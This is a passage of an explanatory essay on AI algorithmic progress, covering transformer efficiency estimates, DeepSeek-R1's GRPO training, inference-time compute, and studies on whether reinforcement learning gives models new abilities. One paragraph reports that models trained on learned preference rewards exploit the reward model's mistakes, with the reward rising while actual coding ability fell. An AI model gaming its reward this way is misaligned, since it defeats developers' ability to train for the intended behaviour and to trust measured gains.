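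The 2025 estimates from Gundlach and colleagues look much like this example. By Forethought's account, they put the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold at the scale of 2017 and 846-fold by 2025, even without the later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress can depend entirely on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with the same improved design gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

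A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would produce this error. The commenter argued that their data include models of different sizes from the same years, so if later models were no better than earlier ones of equal size, the formula should show no progress in methods. But the commenter conceded that time and computation were so closely linked in the data that the results were very noisy. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has since largely accepted the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that much of the measured gain could have come from scaling up "a tiny handful of algorithmic innovations".

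Ho also has reservations about the new evidence. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the paper extends their curves to about 10^23, roughly a million times as many. Gundlach and colleagues tested their estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The estimate then ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might show a smaller gap.

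The general pattern has some independent support. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a review of published work that put the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. In an experiment by the same team, three smaller improvements together brought only a 3.5-fold gain. The transformer's advantage therefore probably grew with scale, but nobody has measured how large it became.

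### A large idea with a gradual effect

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is much less even than people had thought, with years of small changes followed by larger transitions. This favours Yudkowsky's side of the old debate. If two changes produced most of an apparently smooth trend, the trend doesn't show that researchers find good ideas at a steady rate. Two cases are also too few to estimate how large the next such idea will be.

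Yet the transformer fell well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to count a jump in its study of other technologies. According to Ho and colleagues, the computation used in training doubled every six months while methods improved about 2.7-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 11-fold a year. At that rate, their 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer equals about ten months of progress, and even the 91-fold estimate equals less than two years. Much of the benefit also came later, as developers could afford larger training runs, so the transformer's effect was closer to a change in the rate of progress than to a one-off jump.

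The transformer's effect was gradual partly because researchers discovered it while training runs were still small, so its advantage grew as the runs did. If the field had instead scaled LSTMs up to 10^23 operations before discovering the transformer, the switch would have brought a 650-fold gain almost at once, according to the fitted curves. With few improvements in methods before then, earlier progress would have come mostly from computation growing about fourfold a year, and the switch would have equalled nearly five years of that progress.

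Forethought suggests that such a long delay would be unlikely because a scale-dependent idea becomes easier to notice as computation grows. With enough computation, even a poor version of the idea beats a carefully tuned rival. A badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times as good as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times as good, but people would still notice the difference. For a late discovery to cause a large jump, there would therefore have to be some reason why people had not tried even a crude version of the idea at scale.

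Some ideas do become useful only at larger scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem and the benefit was hard to see. It became important as models grew. The idea was already public, so developers could adopt it when it became useful, and it did not have to cause a sudden jump in capability.

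Forethought also argues that scale-dependence makes past progress a weaker guide to the future. If each level of computation makes new ideas worthwhile, those that become useful at 10^32 operations might be much more or much less valuable than those found so far. Forethought adds that past progress may be even more concentrated in a few large ideas than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They credit mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network is active for each piece of text, with a constant twofold gain. Two other studies put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, and both found that it grew with scale.

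### How much was left for smaller ideas

If the transformer and the rebalancing of data account for most of the trend, the remaining improvements in the learning algorithm must have been modest. Byrnes puts them at probably less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026, or around 30% a year. He treats other kinds of progress separately, including longer context windows, software that makes better use of chips, and better training data.

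As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with nanochat, a small open project that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he did not measure them. He chose them to show that his account was plausible.

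Byrnes is also sceptical of a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were producing a fourfold gain each year. That would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of this gain is counted twice. If a company buys more chips, its efficiency may fall from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Engineers who restore it to 60% could claim a 1.5-fold gain, although the company's growth in computation already includes the benefit. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model and that Amodei knows far more than he does.

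One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had left many innovations untested, including an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter credited with a twofold gain by itself. Hans Gundlach replied that these were important but came after the period his group was studying. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Byrnes, whose estimate runs to 2026. After the discussion with commenters, he raised that estimate from between three- and fivefold to tenfold.

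The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, a Google DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the computation. Since no published algorithm explained the difference, the commenter took it as evidence of large unpublished improvements. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

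Another commenter objected to the division between data and algorithms. When a system learns from games it has played against itself, for example, an algorithm produces the data. Reinforcement learning can also make previously worthless data useful. The objection is fair for the most recent models, and it means a new way of learning might first appear in the statistics as better data.

### Better data and the faster estimates

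Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call progress in algorithms is progress in data. He adds that algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, as reinforcement learning started to work and large laboratories made bigger changes to their model designs.

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the relative contributions of data and model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. When they changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

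Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They think it mainly made much larger training runs possible, by preventing failures and saving memory. Their experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, so they could not detect gains that appear only in larger models. Filtering data carefully may also matter less for large models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality.

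The two estimates that cover only the years from 2023 onwards are much higher than the others, although they measure different things:

| Estimate | Period | Basis | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 version | 2012–2023 | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.2-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6-fold |
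| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 2023–2025 | Broad benchmark index | 16- to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho's personal best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | Early 2026 | All stages of training | 10-fold |

The highest figures come from an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of how quickly the minimum computation needed to reach a given benchmark score has fallen. The rate depends heavily on how the results for different scores are combined. The median is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is close to 60-fold. The author forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

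This measures how fast other developers can match an ability level that someone has already reached. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Distillation requires someone to have trained the larger model first, so this example doesn't show that the best models could improve at the same rate. The two high estimates also include some gains from later stages of training, such as those that produce reasoning models.

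Ho's personal best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, has an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and he points out that the central figure of tenfold looks strange. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, appeared almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependence both help to explain this, but he is not sure they account for the full difference. He also cites economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

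### What Byrnes infers about a new paradigm

Byrnes is more interested in how quickly a replacement for language models would become efficient than in forecasting language models themselves. On one view, once people try to do something in machine learning, they soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. On the opposing view, it takes thousands of person-years to find the many improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. If the opposing view is right, the first version of a new paradigm would be inefficient, and people would have years to prepare. They would have much less warning if the first view is right.

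Byrnes thinks the history of language models suggests that a learning algorithm reaches its ceiling quickly, because he finds little improvement in the algorithm after the transformer, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. He links this view to Christiano, who in 2018 thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could come close to the state of the art within three years. Unlike Christiano, Byrnes allows that a completely different approach may be hard to discover in the first place.

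The history of language models supports predicting a sudden jump only if the next paradigm needs much less computation and data than the transformer did. The transformer's algorithm may have had little room for improvement early on, but its abilities took years to grow because developers needed larger computers and more data. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need very little computation and no large store of human text. If he is right, it would avoid the main causes of the transformer's slow growth, but the history of language models gives no evidence that such a paradigm exists.

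## Late 2024: how reasoning models are trained and what was new in them

The record of 2012 to 2023 ends just before developers began training language models to reason at length. OpenAI announced the first of these reasoning models, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes its training in detail, and much of what outsiders know about how reasoning models are trained comes from that paper.

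### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that the company had already pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To find out how far reinforcement learning could go by itself, DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked solutions. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
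2. A program checked the final answers. In mathematics it compared them with the known solution and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming it ran the code on test cases.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
4. It adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer, but no reward depended on how it reasoned. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

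The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its name comes from the comparison in the third step, which gives each answer an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards are spread out. Suppose the question is what remainder 2^10 leaves when divided by 7. The correct answer is 2, because 1,024 is 146 × 7 + 2. If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43:

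| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

The algorithm then makes the first answer, including every step of its reasoning, more likely and the other three less likely. A correct answer counts for more when fewer answers in the group are correct. If only one answer in a group of 16 were correct, its advantage would be 3.87. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of the algorithm that discards such groups. The method therefore depends on a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

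To turn advantages into new weights, GRPO maximises the average of this expression over many answers:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{KL}$$

The ratio ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing answer *i*, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the answer was generated. The "clip" limits how much the training objective can increase by making one good answer more likely, which keeps a lucky success from changing the model too much at once. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

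An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, often as large as the model being trained, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is especially hard when the reasoning is long, because the model may later reject what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. But when Guo and colleagues compared the two on a smaller model, a carefully tuned PPO came close to matching GRPO. GRPO made training easier, but it doesn't explain most of the gain in ability.

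### What R1-Zero learned

Guo and colleagues tested R1-Zero during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy further, to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew longer, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200 because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum answer length.

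The rise from 15.6% exaggerates the improvement over what users already had, because it starts from a raw pre-trained model. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 39.2%, and the finished R1 scored about twice that, 79.8%. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the difference. On the 2025 contest, held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and the chat model solved 22%.

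R1-Zero might also have picked up its style of reasoning from text written by other AI models, since V3-Base's training data included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. To test this, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without examples from o1, though the result was far below R1-Zero's.

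In DeepSeek's early trials, the new method produced substantial gains only with base models of 32 billion parameters or more. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and their longer answers became repetitive. Years of scaling up pre-training had therefore helped to make the method work.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning from earlier versions that had led to correct answers. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. These stages made R1 much more useful in general than R1-Zero, but raised its AIME score by only about two points.

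### More computation for each answer

The other half of the method is inference-time compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, showed in two charts that the model's accuracy on AIME rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and also with the computation used to answer. Both charts plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the computation, as with the scaling laws for pre-training.

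A developer can have the model try a problem many times, as well as letting it write a longer chain of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using another trained model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

Repeated attempts did little for models without the new training. Guo and colleagues found that a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On a wider set of 2024 contest problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting among 16 attempts barely helped, although it used more tokens in total than R1. Within one long chain, a model can build on its earlier steps and correct them, which it can't do across separate attempts. GPT-4o and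 R1 also differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole gap.

The gains were also uneven. Human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. OpenAI entered a specially trained version in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

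In December 2024 OpenAI showed results from o1's successor, o3. The most striking were on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that are meant to be easy for people but require a solver to work out an unfamiliar rule. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 puzzles that had not been published:

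| | Lower computation | Higher computation |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize updated these cost estimates in December 2025, using the price of a later model. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Using about 170 times as much computation raised the score by 12 points.

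This was a huge improvement for language models in a few months, but a much smaller jump for AI as a whole. Years earlier, simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules could solve up to half of such puzzles, and a combination of low-cost entries to ARC Prize's own contest could now score 81% on another private set. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested.

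None of these scores is impressive by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI is retiring o1, and the models that reached Olympiad gold in July 2025 solved much harder problems. ARC Prize was already planning a harder set of puzzles when it published o3's results, because the first set was nearly saturated. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, lists o3's 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a record. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of that benchmark by September 2026.

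### Old ingredients and a new combination

Nearly every part of the method had a precursor in earlier public research. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, dates from 2022. A method called STaR, from the same year, had a model write out its reasoning and then trained it on the examples that led to correct answers.

Reinforcement learning on language models was not new either. Paul Christiano led work in 2017 on learning from human preferences, and OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the approach to a language model in 2022. A second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. But with enough training, a model learns to exploit the second network's mistakes. Guo and colleagues saw the reward keep rising while the model got worse at programming, so they used preference rewards only for the last 400 steps of R1's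 training. R1-Zero could train for 10,400 steps because an automatic check of the answer is harder to exploit.

DeepSeek had published the GRPO algorithm seven months before o1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. This fits Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version comes first. But the earlier version can give little warning, since a five-point gain in February did not make it obvious how well o1 would perform in September.

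| Ingredient | Earlier form | What changed in o1 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer pre-trained on text | R1 kept the same network as V3 |
| Written reasoning | Short chains that a prompt elicited | Long chains that the model learned to write and correct |
| Learning from its own answers | Training on the successful ones | R1 also learned from the unsuccessful ones |
| Reward | Mostly predicted human preferences | Mostly automatic checks, which allowed much longer training |
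| Extra computation per answer | Votes among separate attempts | A single attempt also improved with more computation |

The new elements were the combination, the scale of the reinforcement learning, and the discovery that the model needed so little guidance. DeepSeek had also tried two more elaborate ideas. Rewarding each step of the reasoning was not worth the effort, because good steps are hard to define and check. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo had used, but there are far more ways to continue a text than a game of Go. The simple version worked better and has lasted. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) still uses GRPO as the baseline and reports a 6-point improvement over it on five mathematics tests.

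The method's components built on existing work, so the case for calling it a new paradigm depends on what developers could now scale.

### How people interpreted it at the time

OpenAI said o1 could be improved in a new way, through more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and that the limits on scaling this approach were quite different from those on pre-training. François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, went further in its report on o3, writing: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small programs and could retrieve the right one for a familiar task, but couldn't combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar one. He thought o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model to judge them.

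Chollet said his account of how o3 works was speculation, and R1 soon cast doubt on parts of it. He believed that such systems relied on reasoning examples labelled by human experts, but R1-Zero learned without them. It also had no separate search procedure. *o1 a technical primer* had already described o1 as a model that learned to search within its own chain of thought. Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", yet R1 improved greatly on DeepSeek's chat model, which had the same architecture. R1 doesn't reveal how o3 works, but it shows that a large gain in reasoning doesn't require a new kind of network or an added search system. Chollet's main point, that something other than a larger pre-training run had produced the gain, still holds.

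Dario Amodei saw reasoning models as partly a break from earlier scaling and partly a continuation of it. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) distinguished innovations that make the same kind of training cheaper from rarer ones that change what developers scale up. It put reasoning models in the second group, calling them a "powerful new paradigm" that was still early on its scaling curve. Amodei wrote that companies had spent so little on this stage of training that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains, and that they were now trying to reach hundreds of millions or billions. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) similarly described an additional paradigm that could advance alongside pre-training.

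DeepSeek's costs fit Amodei's account. Guo and colleagues put the chip time for R1's extra training at $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. Neither figure includes the cost of the research behind it. If the gains came quickly because spending on this extra training started so low, they should slow once it costs as much as pre-training.

A low starting cost also made the method easy to copy. Lawfare noted in early 2025 that the algorithms were only lines of code and did not need massive computation at first. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, so the new paradigm did not give its first developer a long lead. Amodei thought this was temporary and that large budgets would soon matter again. He also considered R1 less interesting as engineering than V3. He had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, since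 he headed a competing company and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China. One reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of his essay, asked whether he was deliberately underemphasising R1-Zero.

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that reasoning models were best understood as continuous with earlier innovations. Much of its argument was about business. It doubted that reasoning models would greatly change how companies divide computation between developing models and serving customers. It also saw them as part of a long trend of AI taking on new tasks. It still expected fast progress in mathematics, giving a roughly 60% chance that AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027, but it expected slower progress on work that is hard to check, such as video editing.

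Public forecasts of when AGI would arrive hardly changed after o3. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* noted that the expected date moved about a year earlier on two forecasting sites, which was within their usual fluctuations. It suggested that forecasters had already allowed for this kind of progress, since chain-of-thought reasoning was not new.

In a comment on that essay, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, described how reasoning models could lead to lasting acceleration. Each problem that o1 solved could become training data for its successor, so the main use of such a model might be to build a better one. Using more computation to answer would soon bring diminishing returns by itself, but a smarter model could make better use of it. Gwern cautioned, however, that unless the models' new skills carried over to very different tasks, the training might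 be "one weird trick" that raised benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to its normal rate.

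## 2025: whether reasoning training adds abilities, and how far it scales

R1-Zero could learn only from problems that its base model already solved some of the time, so it was unclear whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities or only made it use more often what it had learned from text. Reasoning models look like an extension of the old paradigm if the training mostly draws out abilities learned in pre-training, and more like a new paradigm if it creates them. In 2025, some researchers began testing whether it does, while others tried to estimate how long the rapid gains could last.

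### What a base model can do with enough attempts

Most of these tests use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, the measure also picks up problems that the model solves very rarely. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Since nobody knows *p*, researchers draw a larger number of answers, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* would include a correct one:

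$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion against versions that other groups had trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results on programming and on mathematics with pictures followed the same pattern.

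Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 problems that it had not seen in training:

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Two problems are enough to see how accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to zero:

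| Attempts per problem | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training can have this effect because rare successes seldom appear among the answers the model learns from. If the base model generates a group of 16 answers to the second problem, there is a 72% chance that all of them are wrong, in which case it learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, its successes on easier problems push it towards methods that may not work on the second.

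At large *k*, lucky guesses can also count as successes. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hardest ones it solved. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helped models find answers they could already reach, and that the base model still limited which problems they could solve. A small model that instead learned from a stronger model's written reasoning could solve more problems than before, even at large *k*.

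These findings count against the idea that reasoning training is a new way of acquiring abilities, but they don't show that its gains are small. One right answer in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which one is right. Greater reliability also lets a model complete long tasks it would otherwise fail, because every step has to be right.

The study also used fairly small models and short training runs. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and Yue and colleagues' own run stopped after 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. They left open whether much more training could eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

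### Longer training and new procedures

Some replies challenged the measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concluded that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues partly meet this objection because they read some answers themselves, but they could check only a few dozen problems by hand.

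NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) trained a model for much longer, with extra measures to keep its answers varied. Its developers reported that the model could then solve some puzzles that the starting model couldn't solve even with a great many attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, compared ProRL's models with their starting model question by question, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model could. Both solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793.

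The benefit was therefore mostly in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL was ahead at first (28% to 4%) but behind after 1,024 attempts (30% to 40%). It kept its lead on three other puzzles, even at the largest number of attempts tested. Unusually, DeepSeek had already trained ProRL's starting model on reasoning that R1 wrote, so the comparison measures what more reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model and gives little evidence of what the first round added.

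Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can be surer about what the model has seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a programming language invented for the study and based on an old puzzle game about sorting robots. On one family of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers then gave it partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after that switch, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Its accuracy then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole family.

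This was a real discontinuity on one kind of puzzle, though far from a jump in the best available AI. It also depended on the partial credit, which rewarded the model for getting closer to a solution. The trained models still did badly on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics problems, had likewise found large gains on the skills that models practised but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

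In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model developing a new procedure during reinforcement learning. They first trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then gave the model problems too long to solve one rule at a time within its 256-token limit, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter.

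Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the base model solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. Reinforcement learning first made the model better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training, the model began to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and by about 12,500 rounds, it was using these shortcuts more often than the original rules. It could then reliably solve even the hardest problems within 16 attempts. A model that instead imitated its own successful answers improved faster at first but soon stalled, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same main result when they trained an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits.

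### Why the studies disagree

Abdulsalam and colleagues' model already knew every rule that its shortcuts combined. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reported a similar result for functions that transform text. Through reinforcement learning, a model that already knew two functions learned to apply one after the other, and it could then handle longer chains that it had never practised. Training it to predict the same data as text did not have this effect. By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that in algebra, even when a model knew each step separately, reinforcement learning extended its ability to combine them only if its earlier training had included some two-part problems.

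*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem that combined them, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models but raised the third from zero to 48% accuracy. The difference, according to the training records, was that the third model had solved 6 of its 2,000 practice problems at least once, which gave the training correct answers to reward. When Qu showed one of the other models 100 worked examples of combined operations, its accuracy rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

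A model can therefore learn new combinations if it has the parts and occasionally puts them together by chance. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. These experiments used toy tasks and very small models, but the starting point also mattered in larger ones. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pre-trained model and improved both its pass@1 and its pass@32. When they first trained the same model on worked solutions, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

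Training can also extend what a model can solve when it includes a few solutions from a stronger system. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what each of five models could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a stronger system's solutions to about 20 such problems, then continued reinforcement learning. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ability came from the stronger system's solutions, so this result doesn't show what the best models, which have no stronger system to learn from, could discover alone.

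Even a clear rise in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned something new, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training raises the rate to one in 100, success in 1,024 attempts is almost certain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such shifts can explain why coverage widens on some tasks and narrows on others. After they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle but fell on the 2024 AIME. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. With such a small sample, many of those methods may have been ones the base model could already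 use, but rarely did.

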